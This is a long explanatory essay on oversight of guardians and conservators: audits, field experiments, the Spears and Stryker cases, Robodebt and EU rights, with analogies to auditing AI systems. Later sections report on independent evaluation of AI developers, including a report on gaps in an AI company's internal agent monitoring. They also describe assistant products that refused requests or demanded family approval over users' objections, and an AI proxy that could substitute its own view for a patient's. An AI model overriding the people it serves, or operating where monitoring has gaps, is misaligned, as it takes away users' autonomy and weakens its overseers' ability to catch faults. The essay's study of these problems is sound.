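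The 11 living wards without a hearing are the worst result here, because an auditor had reported a possible loss to the court and the court did nothing. The 75 are harder to judge, since some conservators will have produced a missing receipt or explained an odd purchase.

The researchers interviewed six judges and judicial officers and found that they disagreed about their own powers. A judicial officer who specialised in probate said the statute let the court take whatever action was necessary to protect the ward's money. Some general judges believed they had to wait for a lawyer or another outsider to bring the matter before them. They also mentioned lack of time, the cost of lawyers and tense families.

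A finding that leads to no action deters a thief no more than a missed theft does. If judges act on only half of the thefts that auditors uncover, the effective value of d falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Even with an audit every year, the penalty needed to deter a $40,000 theft then rises from $10,000 to $60,000. A state in that position might gain more from training judges, or from requiring a hearing within a month of every finding of possible loss, than from hiring more auditors.

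Texas had the opposite problem, with reviewers in the field but almost no auditing. By May 2024 the state's programme had completed only one in-depth financial review, according to the Texas State Auditor's Office. A conservator in Texas was therefore very unlikely to face a state audit, though the local court might still look closely, whereas Minnesota conservators could expect an auditor to examine their first account. The Texas reviewers had far more files to read than Minnesota's auditors, and they spent their time identifying missing documents. Staff numbers alone do not explain the difference, because the Texas team later grew to 19 people, more than the number of auditors Minnesota had in 2016.

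### Whom should the auditor work for?

Minnesota's auditors work for the court system whose judges appoint conservators and approve their accounts. An auditor who uncovers a long-running theft may also expose a judge's several years of careless approvals. New Mexico avoided this conflict in a pilot project by having the State Auditor, who works outside the courts, audit conservators' reports. The courts first paid for the work from a one-time appropriation, and the State Auditor then received money for three full-time posts in fiscal 2020, according to Boyko and colleagues.

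An outsider may also notice problems that a court has come to overlook. In Nebraska, state auditors checking a benefits programme in 2013 found that the owner of a guardianship company had not filed her annual reports. They told the county attorney, who suspended the company's bank accounts and discovered that she had stolen more than $25,000. The National Center for State Courts describes a different remedy in Palm Beach County, Florida, where a probate judge had married a professional conservator whose cases went before his colleagues. The reforms that followed included rotating the judges and assigning professional guardians to cases at random.

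### What field experiments found

None of the guardianship programmes included a comparison group, so the best evidence on whether audits change behaviour comes from other fields. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before the work began, officials told a randomly chosen group of villages that they were certain to be audited. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with each village's reported spending.

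Missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2%. That is a large effect, but a good deal was still missing even when an audit was certain. Some of the remainder may be measurement error. The rest fits the deterrence formula if auditors often missed theft or if the penalties were small. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some of them switched to a practice auditors would not catch. Inviting villagers to meetings where officials had to account for the money had little effect on average.

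Brazil's federal government chose municipalities for audit by public lottery. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that auditors had visited before with those they were visiting for the first time. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of later legal action by 20%. In the economists' model, most of the fall comes from politicians' greater fear of legal and other consequences outside elections. Olken found a much larger fall in Indonesia, of almost a third, but he measured how officials behaved when they knew an audit was coming. The Brazilian study measured the effect of an audit that had already happened, when the next one was uncertain.

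The evidence on who should pay auditors comes from Gujarat, in western India, where the most polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 factories over two years. Under the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%.

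For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

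The changes were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the common fund and how much from the repeat measurements. An auditor with a secure fee and no one checking her might have been careless instead of dishonest. Still, many of these auditors also worked for factories under the old rules, so bad character is a poor explanation for the false reports.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a second Gujarat experiment by the same four economists. They doubled inspections at some factories and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's inspectors had already been good at picking the worst polluters, and the economists estimated that a visit the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. This supports risk-based audits over random ones where the people choosing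 want to find offenders. It would be unwise to give the same discretion to a monitor as familiar with the overseer as the Ventura County court was with Angelique Friend.

The effects of auditing village officials, mayors and factory owners may not be the same size for guardians, because those groups expect inspectors and handle more money than most people who act as guardian for a parent. A state introducing audits could measure the effect on guardians by choosing at random which counties start first.

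### How often should someone audit an AI?

Paul makes perhaps a few hundred payments a year from Ruth's money. An AI system can make a million decisions a day. If a monitor audits it every 90 days and never misses a fault, a fault that starts at a random moment lasts 45 days on average before the monitor catches it, and the system makes about 45 million decisions in that time. If each audit has only an 80% chance of catching the fault (d = 0.8), the average rises to 67.5 million. Even with perfect audits, a fault that spoils one decision in a thousand would produce about 45,000 wrong decisions.

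For a system that makes about a million decisions a day, it makes more sense to schedule audits by the number of decisions than by the number of days. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 randomly chosen decisions every day and recognises 80% of the errors she sees. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, she will find her first error after about six days, or roughly six million decisions. A single error doesn't prove a systematic fault, and she would probably never see a fault that affects one decision in ten million. But her 18,000 checks a quarter would reveal most common faults much sooner than a quarterly audit. Having a person approve every decision is unrealistic at this scale, and human attention also weakens as more of the work becomes automatic.

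Audits should also depend on whether a decision can be undone. If a shopping assistant overcharges someone, the company can refund the money. If the state agency wrongly cuts a disabled man's home care and he goes six weeks without help in the bath, it can't give him those weeks back, and he may have fallen. The agency's software sets hours for 10,000 people and might make only about 1,200 decisions in 45 days, far fewer than the shopping assistant, but the agency still needs someone to check a sample of cuts before they take effect.

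Minnesota's practice of auditing the first account would also work well for AI. A new version of a model, or a change to the agency's rules, can alter how the system treats everyone at once, so audits should take place after each important change as well as on a regular schedule.

The deterrence formula applies to the company or agency in control, and the sums can be much larger than in guardianship. If steering customers towards favoured sellers earns a developer $50 million a year, and a regulator has a one-in-four chance of auditing and an 80% chance of noticing the steering, the penalty must be at least $200 million. California's SB 53, which covers different conduct, caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation.

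### Who audits AI in 2026?

Since July 2023, New York City has required any employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The employer or the tool's seller hires the auditor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students check 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Each employer decides whether the law covers its software, so the researchers could not tell which of the other 373 were breaking the law and which were exempt. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

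For the most capable AI models, the developer usually selects the outside evaluator and decides what the evaluator may see. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions, but they choose the evaluators themselves. Some nonprofit evaluators refuse fees from developers, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute are publicly funded, but both generally need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

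An audit that requires a developer's consent can still criticize that developer. In October 2026 the nonprofit METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. But a developer that dislikes such a report can decline the next request, much as a Gujarat factory could hire a different auditor.

The European Commission has a stronger power under the AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. This is the nearest equivalent to a court sending its own auditor to a conservator, though its value will depend on how often the Commission uses it.

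Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made a weaker promise on 9 November 2026 when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), reported that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. In the deterrence formula, "where appropriate" lets each company influence its chance of being audited, and the declaration does little to establish a penalty.

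A scheme closer to the Gujarat experiment would charge developers a levy in proportion to their revenue, pay auditors from the common fund, and assign them by lot from a list of qualified firms. But few people can audit a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. If the list had only five firms and two were excluded for conflicts of interest, the lottery would always choose among the same three. Developers would also worry about trade secrets and security if more outsiders had access to unreleased models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose levels of assurance that rise with the depth of an auditor's access, which would at least let readers of an audit know how much the auditor could see.

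The repeat measurements would be easier to copy. A second reviewer could recheck a random tenth of the decisions the first auditor had passed, without knowing the first result. If the auditor had passed 1,000 decisions and the reviewer found errors in 8 of the 100 she rechecked, the auditor had probably missed errors in about 80 of the 1,000. The regulator would then have an estimate of d for that auditor. No court in the guardianship programmes described here appears to have had such an estimate for its own auditors.

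## How can the people decided for be heard?

Even a perfect audit of Paul Dahl's accounts would not show whether his mother, Ruth, is lonely, whether anyone helps her wash, or whether she wants to stay in her own house. Ruth knows these things, but she may struggle to get anyone to listen. A judge has already found that she cannot make decisions reliably, so anyone who hears her complaint has an official reason to doubt it. Paul may hold her telephone, decide who visits, and control the money that would pay a lawyer. Her complaint may also be mistaken for a symptom. People with dementia often make false accusations of theft, so if Ruth says her son is stealing from her, a doctor may dismiss the accusation even if it is true.

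A ward has several ways to reach the court, and her guardian or the court can block most of them.

| Channel | Who can open or block it | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and presence at the hearing | The person asking for the guardianship, and whoever looks after the ward | That person at first, sometimes the ward in the end |
| A lawyer | The court, which appoints or approves one | The ward if she can afford it, otherwise the public |
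| A court visitor | The court | The ward or the county in Washington State |
| A complaint | The court or agency that receives it | The public or licence fees, though relatives pay their own lawyers |
| Family and friends | The guardian | The visitors themselves |

A ward who attends her hearing can respond to what others say about her. About half the wards in the Associated Press's 1987 sample did not attend theirs, but AP did not test whether judges decided differently when the ward was there. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because the absent wards were probably sicker on average.

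A lawyer can file papers and question witnesses, which few wards could do alone. But unlike Ruth's lawyer, some American lawyers in these cases argue for what they think is good for the ward rather than what the ward wants. If such a lawyer agrees with the guardian, the judge may never hear the ward's view.

### A lawyer and a visitor: Britney Spears

Britney Spears did not want her father in charge, according to a lawyer she consulted when her conservatorship began in 2008. The judge found her incapable of hiring a lawyer and appointed Samuel Ingham, who represented her for the next thirteen years. Her father's side later argued that she could have asked to end the conservatorship at any time and never had. In June 2021 The New York Times published details from confidential court records showing that she had objected for years.

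At a closed hearing in 2014, Ingham told the judge that Spears wanted the conservatorship to end and wanted to explore replacing her father, whom she believed to be drinking. Her father's lawyers replied that he had passed his scheduled alcohol tests. He had taken one random test and refused any more, and the judge took his side, asking, "And who is she to be demanding that of anybody?" The judge offered to consider ending the conservatorship if Spears established a good relationship with a therapist and passed a year of drug tests, but promised nothing. The judge and lawyers on both sides also suggested that her boyfriend might be provoking her discontent.

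In 2016, Spears told a visiting court investigator that the conservatorship had "too much control" and that her father would not let her re-stain her kitchen cabinets because of the cost. Her fortune was close to $60 million in 2021. According to staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee, state law requires a conservator to accommodate the ward's wishes unless that would breach the conservator's duties or put an unreasonable expense on the ward's estate. The investigator recorded Spears's complaints and called for a path to independence, but recommended that the conservatorship continue, citing her complex finances, susceptibility to undue influence and intermittent drug problems.

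Spears may not have had privacy when she used these channels. In September 2021 The New York Times reported the account of Alex Vlasov, a former employee of the security firm her father had hired. Vlasov said the firm copied her messages to a second device. Screenshots he supplied showed that her father monitored her texts with Ingham. Vlasov also had more than 180 hours of recordings from a device hidden in her bedroom, some from around the time of the investigator's visit, and the newspaper confirmed that they were authentic. A former FBI agent concluded that a security employee had bugged the room, according to a court filing obtained by ET. Her father's lawyer said her father had acted within his authority and with the knowledge and consent of Spears, Ingham and/or the court.

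In 2019, Spears tried to hire another lawyer while she was in a mental health facility. She needed the court's approval to hire him, and she wanted to meet him before deciding, but she expected her father's side to refuse a meeting. She suggested that he pose as a plumber, but he declined. A week later she wrote that her father had taken her phone after learning about the lawyer. She was also paying for both sides of the dispute. One set of her father's lawyers charged $890,000 for about four months of work, including media strategy.

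On 23 June 2021, Spears addressed Judge Brenda Penny by telephone for 24 minutes, according to Mamamia. She called the conservatorship abusive. She said she had stayed away from court because "I don't think I was heard on any level", Good Morning America (2021) reported. She also said she had not known she could petition to end the conservatorship, according to Bustle.

Judge Penny praised Spears's courage but said her lawyers had to file a formal petition before the court could act, according to DW's *Britney Spears asks judge to end her conservatorship*. Ending the conservatorship may have required a petition, but the Senate committee's staff had noted that a California judge can order a review without one. Someone then petitioned the court to appoint another guardian to help Spears look for a lawyer, according to Baer's *Here's The Official Transcript Of Britney Spears' Explosive Conservatorship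 Hearing*.

On 14 July, Penny let Spears hire Mathew Rosengart, a former federal prosecutor (*With new lawyer, Britney Spears renews plea to end conservatorship*, The Christian Science Monitor, 2021). Rosengart quickly asked the court to remove her father. In September, her father asked the court to consider ending the conservatorship. Penny suspended him on 29 September and ended the conservatorship on 12 November, four months after Spears got a lawyer of her choice.

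The new lawyer may not deserve all the credit, since Spears had testified publicly three weeks before he took over, and reporters and fans were watching. But she had already made many of the same complaints in 2014, 2016 and 2019. Ingham had passed some of them on to the court, yet by June 2021 he had not petitioned to end the conservatorship or to remove her father permanently. When a ward is allowed to choose her lawyer, someone who wants her money might choose for her, but a judge can reduce that risk by asking her privately how she found the lawyer.

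### Notice, family and complaints: Steven Stryker

Steven Stryker, a 75-year-old Navy veteran, had a chronic condition that made it hard to swallow. In August 2018, a hospital in Orlando, Florida, asked a court to appoint an emergency guardian for him and recommended Rebecca Fierle, a professional guardian. The hospital said in its petition that his daughter's whereabouts were unknown. Spectrum News (2019) reported that her contact details were on a form in the hospital's files, and that investigators also found them with a quick Google search. Notice to relatives is of little use if the person seeking the guardianship doesn't look for them. A court clerk could have made the same search in minutes.

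Fierle had a do-not-resuscitate order placed in Stryker's medical records, so staff would not try to revive him if his heart or breathing stopped. She told investigators that Stryker had agreed to the order, and that the issue was quality of life rather than quantity. His daughter Kim, his friend Linda Lanier and a psychiatrist all contradicted her account of his wishes, according to the Orlando Sentinel's *Man died after Orlando legal guardian filed 'do not resuscitate' order* (2019). The psychiatrist, Kirtikumar Pandya, believed that Stryker could not make every decision but could decide that he wanted to live. Pandya asked the Tampa hospital then treating Stryker to cancel the order and hold an ethics consultation. Those at the meeting concluded that the decision was Fierle's because a court had appointed her.

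Lanier said Fierle had refused to let her visit. Under the 2017 model law behind Washington's statute, a guardian without a court order may generally keep a relative or existing friend away for at most seven business days, and only to prevent significant harm.

Kim Stryker complained to the Florida court on 9 May 2019, and officials forwarded her email to the state office that regulates professional guardians. Her father died four days later, and staff did not try to resuscitate him because of the do-not-resuscitate order. Investigators interviewed her on 2 July. A complaint process that takes weeks may be adequate for billing disputes, but Stryker needed someone who could suspend the order the day she complained.

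Judge Janet Thorpe found that Fierle had abused her powers by requesting do-not-resuscitate orders without permission from families or the court, and sought to remove her from 98 cases. Fierle resigned. Thorpe then revoked all such orders Fierle had signed for her wards and required court approval for new ones, according to a news report republished by NASGA (2019), a group that campaigns against guardianship abuse. Nobody knew how many wards had these orders, because guardianship files did not usually include them.

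Prosecutors charged Fierle with aggravated abuse and neglect of an elderly person. Pandya testified that Stryker had problems with memory and judgement but clearly wanted treatment to continue (Cordeiro, 2022, *Orlando guardian's client wanted to live, but she overruled him*). ABC Action News' *Embattled former professional guardian signs plea deal before trial* reports that the trial ended with a hung jury and that Fierle later pleaded no contest to neglect under a plea deal. She received four years' probation, during which she may not work closely with people who need assistance.

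FOX 13 News' *Legal guardian who pled guilty in elderly man's death sentenced* calls the guardian's plea guilty, but it was a no contest plea, which accepts a conviction without admitting guilt. Investigators concluded that the do-not-resuscitate order directly caused Stryker's death, but no jury made that finding, and nobody can know whether resuscitation would have saved him.

In most states, a patient can withdraw a do-not-resuscitate order whatever his mental state, according to Bioethics Today's *An American Horror Story*. This rule is sensible because a confused man may die if doctors wrongly reject his wish to live, whereas if they wrongly accept it, he may receive treatment he would once have refused. The rule lets a ward stop one irreversible act without giving him control over every other decision.

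### What if the objection is wrong?

Some wards object to care they need. Dementia can take away a person's awareness of her own decline, so she may sincerely deny that anything is wrong. One woman told Chang and colleagues that her 92-year-old mother-in-law had knocked off about four side mirrors but kept driving until a mechanic refused to inspect her car. Relatives can also have selfish reasons to complain. A son who says his mother's care home costs too much may be thinking of his inheritance. If courts treated every complaint as proof, few sensible people would agree to be guardians.

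Suppose 50 of 1,000 wards have an abusive guardian. If 80% of the abused wards object to how their guardian treats them, and 40% of the others do too, the court will receive 40 objections from abused wards and 380 from the rest, so fewer than one in ten comes from an abused ward. This is a good reason not to remove a guardian because of a single objection, but it does not justify ignoring one. A court can often start with a quick check, such as a telephone call to the home-care agency named in the accounts. A bank statement can also be useful evidence, even when it comes from a relative whose motives may make his word less reliable.

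### Who speaks for someone who uses an AI assistant?

Families face a similar problem when an AI assistant helps someone with failing memory. Several of the family caregivers Chang and colleagues interviewed wanted the final say over the assistant because they felt responsible for the older person, while others were willing to let it share in decisions. One woman with memory problems wanted to include the assistant in her legal paperwork so it could argue for her end-of-life wishes. Others worried that it might tell their children about their driving.

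The researchers leave open what the assistant should do when the older person wants an advocate and the caregiver wants control. The interviews are weak evidence about people with advanced dementia, because all nine older people with memory problems were well enough to consent to the study.

An AI might also learn someone's wishes while she can still explain them. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train an AI proxy that would make end-of-life choices for them. Participants first told it what they valued and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then decided whether they would want resuscitation in each of five imagined illnesses. After each choice, they saw the AI's recommendation and its reasons, said whether they agreed, and gave feedback for the next round.

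Participants agreed with the AI in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%), but this overstates how well it predicted their wishes. In nine of the 65, the person had first chosen the opposite and then accepted the AI's recommendation. The AI matched the original choice in 56 decisions (75%). A rule that chose resuscitation for everyone in the two milder scenarios and refused it for everyone in the three more severe ones would have matched 53.

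A healthy person may benefit when a good argument changes her mind. But if a patient can no longer argue back, an AI could substitute its own view and present it as hers. Relatives are fallible too, and Sim and colleagues cite evidence that human proxies misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases. The AI's 75% figure doesn't show that it is better, because it came from a single session of imagined illnesses with people who could still correct it. One participant said his trust would depend on who owned and ran the bot.

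In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied products already in use, including health apps and chat companions, among 45 older adults with cognitive impairment. Some products refused risky requests, sent unusual health readings to relatives, or required a family member's approval. One man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, but the app required a second person's face scan. Another man said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," when he objected to consulting his family about things he could decide himself.

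The researchers heard far fewer objections about people with severe impairment, but they interviewed none of the eleven people in that group and relied on doctors and relatives instead. One caregiver said a woman "just does whatever she's told". She may have been content, or she may no longer have been able to explain what bothered her. A man with moderate impairment said the limits would once have made him angry but now suited him, so some acceptance is probably real.

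The study can't show how much, because the researchers interviewed people only once, relied on what those people remembered, and had no usage logs. Doctors also selected the patients. A company that judged its settings only by complaints could easily conclude that the strictest settings worked best for the people least able to complain.

### Why winning an appeal did not stop Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how a government can lose individual cases without correcting the system that produced them. The scheme used simple automation, not modern AI. The welfare agency, Centrelink, compared people's reported fortnightly earnings with annual figures from the tax office. If the figures seemed not to match and the person did not supply other evidence, the software could spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

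Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, so the software assumed she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing. It could then produce a debt for benefits she had been entitled to receive. To disprove the debt, she might have to find payslips several years old.

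Some people appealed and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The government didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions, so the ruling helped one person and remained largely unknown. Other losses ended the same way. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated it as zero before the court could rule on the method.

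In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was not valid. The following May it announced refunds of A$721 million on 470,000 debts. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. Tribunal members could correct the debts that came before them, but they had no power to stop Centrelink from using the formula on everyone else.

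### What rights do people have in the European Union?

EU law gives people several ways to question automated decisions.

| Rule | Date | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Since 25 May 2018 | Ask for human intervention, give her view and contest certain decisions made solely by software |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Since 25 May 2018 | Ask for meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision |
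| AI Act, Article 85 | Since 2 August 2026 | Complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally since 2 August 2026 | Ask for an explanation of a seriously harmful decision based on certain high-risk AI systems |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | As a driver, courier or other platform worker, get an explanation and ask for human review |

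Organisations may dispute how much Article 86 requires them to explain before 2 December 2027, because legislators postponed until then the rules that classify and govern most of the systems it covers. The article also does not itself give anyone a right to have a decision reversed.

Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and an organisation may try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. In February 2025 the court added that a company must explain to a person, in terms she can understand, how it actually used her data, and that giving her a complicated formula is not enough.

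These rights would be of limited help to a father whose daughter controls his AI assistant. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so the daughter would generally owe him no explanation, though the company that sells the assistant might. If he has dementia, he may also be unable to use a right that begins with a written request. The GDPR lets him authorise a nonprofit to complain for him, but he would first have to know that something was wrong.

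### What a usable channel needs

**The overseer must not be able to read or close the channel.** If the daughter tells the assistant to turn away callers, it may turn away her father's brother, his nurse or protective services. The company could build in a short list of contacts that no family member can block, and keep conversations with them out of the logs the daughter sees. The list should stay short because the assistant also protects the father from scammers, who would exploit a longer one.

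The company needs limits on its own access too. If users must report its misconduct through its own assistant, the company can read or lose their complaints. A complaint button that connects users directly to an ombudsman or regulator would avoid this. An AI advocate supplied by the same company would have a conflict of interest, much like a lawyer whom a conservator chose for his ward.

**The person who receives the complaint must be able to act in time.** Stryker's psychiatrist got an ethics meeting, but those present thought they had to defer to the guardian he was challenging. If a state agency's software cuts a disabled man's home care, a reviewer should be able to restore his hours the same day while she investigates. Suppose he is due to lose ten hours a week at $35 an hour. Delaying the cut by two weeks would cost the agency $700 if the cut is correct, and might save him from a fall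 if it is wrong.

**Someone must review the complaints together.** Suppose a rule in the agency's software wrongly cuts the hours of 500 people, 50 of them appeal, and the agency divides the appeals among 25 hearing officers. Each officer sees two mistakes. An office that sorted all the successful appeals by cause could see that 50 of them involved the same rule. The agency should then have to recheck every decision made under that rule, including those affecting the 450 people who never appealed.

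Pooling objections would help with human guardians too. Under the rates in the earlier example, a decent professional with 40 wards could expect about 16 objections, while one who abused all of them could expect 32. A court can learn little from one objection, but it should investigate if 32 of 40 wards object, even if some of them influenced one another.

Random checks of the agency's decisions should include home visits, because some people cannot recognise a problem or ask for help. The visitor should be independent, speak to each person alone first, and ask a relative or carer only about what the person cannot tell her.

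## How can an overseer be removed?

A court that believes a ward's complaint can suspend the guardian while it investigates, replace him, make him repay what he took, or end the guardianship and return the ward's rights. It can order one of these without the others. For example, Britney Spears's father lost his powers on 29 September 2021, but she stayed under conservatorship until 12 November.

### Suspension, replacement, repayment and restoration

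The rules in the table come from the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, the 2017 model law on which Washington based its statute. The Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024) reprints the model law with its drafters' notes. Idaho adopted the act in 2026, and its version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

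| Remedy | Legal test | Who may ask | Who must prove what | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | A removal case is pending, or the guardian is not doing his job effectively and the ward's welfare or property needs immediate action | The act names nobody, so a complaint can prompt the judge | The judge must find that the test is met | Ordinarily the ward, through fees the court approves |
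| Replacement | The guardian failed in his duties, or there is other good cause | The ward, the guardian, or anyone interested in her welfare | No special rule, so whoever wants him out normally has to show why | The ward pays her own lawyer, and pays the guardian for opposing her only as far as that was needed to protect her |
| Repayment | A breach of duty caused a loss, or a conflict of interest tainted a deal | The ward or anyone interested in her welfare | The challenger proves the breach, but a deal with the conservator's close family or own business needs no further proof | The conservator or his surety, though the ward may have to fund the case first |
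| Restoration | The grounds for guardianship no longer exist, ending it is in her best interest, or there is other good cause | The same people as for replacement | Once the ward offers enough evidence, her opponents must prove that the grounds still exist | The same as for replacement |

A judge suspends a guardian by appointing a temporary substitute for up to six months. The guardian has no authority while the substitute is in office. The judge can do this without warning the guardian, but must tell him and the ward within five days.

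A bank can act even sooner. Under the model act, it must refuse to deal with a conservator if it knows he is exploiting the ward, and it may refuse once it has reported a good-faith suspicion to protective services. It can also tell the court, which then has to consider removing him. The committee that revised the act for Kansas worried that banks and hospitals would second-guess honest guardians, so it narrowed the grounds for refusal and proposed that anyone who refuses must report the refusal to the court within ten days.

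The drafters wrote that there may be good cause to replace a guardian who is not at fault, and that a judge may take into account the ward's wish for someone else. Until the end of 2026, the test in the Idaho Legislature's *Removal or resignation of guardian* is whether removal would be in the ward's best interests. The drafters dropped "best interests" because they thought the phrase might restrict judges unnecessarily. The change probably helps a ward who cannot get on with her guardian, though a judge who thinks she is better off with him can still decide that her dislike is not good cause.

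A judge must hold a hearing if the allegations, taken as true, would make removal a reasonable possibility, even if the judge doubts them. The ward may choose her own lawyer for the hearing. If she has none, Idaho's new law requires the court to appoint one in a case against a guardian, on the same terms as at the original hearing. In a case against a conservator, the Idaho Legislature's *Termination of proceeding* leaves the appointment to the judge's discretion. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Enacted UGCOPA Act clarifies guardianship counsel is client-directed* criticises the act's weaker protection in conservatorships. The difference is odd, since a ward whose conservator holds all her money is least able to hire a lawyer herself.

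A guardian who loses the post remains liable for earlier breaches and must still account for the ward's property. Payments that the guardian disclosed and the court approved are usually a harder problem, because a successor will find them very difficult to reopen.

A court that orders repayment should also ask where the money came from. Gregory Oveross, the Los Angeles fiduciary awaiting trial on theft charges he denies, owed $764,000 to the brother of a ward who had died. The brother's son sued, and the family eventually received the inheritance. According to court filings reported by CalMatters, Oveross had paid it with other clients' money.

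The burden of proof matters most when a ward wants his rights back. Suppose a man recovers from a brain injury and brings the court a favourable report from his doctor and proof that he has paid his own bills for six months. Under Idaho's older rule, which FindLaw's *Termination or modification of guardianship* reproduces, his guardian could still win by proving that continuing the guardianship was in the man's best interest. A judge might agree merely because the guardian was better with money. Under the new rule, in the Idaho Legislature's *Termination or Modification of Guardianship for Adult*, the guardian must prove that the grounds for appointing a guardian exist today, and those grounds do not include being worse with money than one's guardian.

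Kansas's committee wanted to go further and struck out the requirement that the ward offer any evidence first, so that the burden would never fall on him.

Guardians who oppose restoring a ward's rights have a conflict of interest, because they keep their control and fees if they win. Colorado forbids guardians from opposing a ward's petition, but they may send the court a written report or ask it for instructions. The model act's drafters considered and rejected that rule, partly because judges might lose useful information and some guardians want to help the ward succeed. They limited the guardian's pay instead. This discourages professionals who would bill for opposing a petition, but does little to stop a son who opposes his mother's petition without pay because he expects to inherit.

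### Can a ward start a review with a letter?

In a state that has adopted the relevant part of the model act, Ruth can write to the court about her guardian. The act calls this a grievance. It must be written or stored electronically, and the writer must reasonably believe that the guardian is breaching his duties. It doesn't have to request any particular action. If Ruth writes, "Paul has not been here since March and the woman who helps me wash has stopped coming," the court has enough to begin.

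The judge must read the letter and, if necessary, the case file. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Grievance Against Guardian or Conservator* (2026), he must schedule a hearing if the letter supports a reasonable belief that it may be appropriate to replace the guardian or to change or end the guardianship. He can also order Paul to produce an account, or appoint a lawyer for Ruth. A friend or relative can write the letter on her behalf.

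The procedure depends on the letter reaching a judge, and the model act does not explain how it gets there. Kansas's committee added a sentence requiring the clerk to forward every grievance to the presiding judge. Its draft also made late or deficient annual reports a reason for a hearing, which would help a ward who cannot write.

A court may ignore a letter if it properly considered a similar one in the previous six months. This means judges don't have to reconsider the same complaint from a relative who writes every week. But if Ruth's first letter was vague and the judge did nothing, he may treat her second, better letter as a repeat. Including new facts, such as the dates of missed visits, would make that less likely.

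The drafters also thought a judge might send some disputes to voluntary mediation, for example when a guardian and the ward's sister disagree about visits. They advised against it when the ward herself complains, because her guardian has so much power over her that her agreement might not be voluntary.

### How often do wards get their rights back?

No national figure exists for how often people under guardianship have their rights restored. The National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency, concluded in 2018 that every state had a process for restoring rights but that people rarely used it. A 2017 study by Erica Wood, Pamela Teaster and Jenica Cassidy found that filing a formal petition was "burdensome or impossible for many individuals". The model act's drafters cite the study, and they allowed informal letters largely because of this burden.

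Another obstacle is finding a lawyer. Cassidy found that lawyers hesitate to represent wards because they may not be paid. To reassure them, the act requires the court to award reasonable fees, but the money generally comes from the ward, so a lawyer may still go unpaid if she has none.

The success rate of petitions can overstate how often wards regain their rights. If ten of 1,000 wards ask a court to restore their rights and seven succeed, the success rate is 70%, but only 0.7% of the wards are free of guardianship. Counting closed cases would also mislead, because many close when the ward dies.

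A low rate of restoring wards' rights would also be partly justified. Few people recover from advanced dementia, and a court that restored such a ward's rights might leave her without the help she needs. A more useful measure would be the rate among people whose condition can improve or who could manage with help, such as those with a brain injury, a mental illness or a mild intellectual disability. Courts could calculate this rate if they recorded why each guardianship began and ended.

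### How long does it take to stop a professional?

California's licensing bureau can fine a fiduciary fairly quickly. In 2025 it took 58 days on average to issue a citation, but suspending or ending a licence took more than two years from the complaint. If Paul were a professional taking $1,500 a month from Ruth, he could take another $36,000 in those two years.

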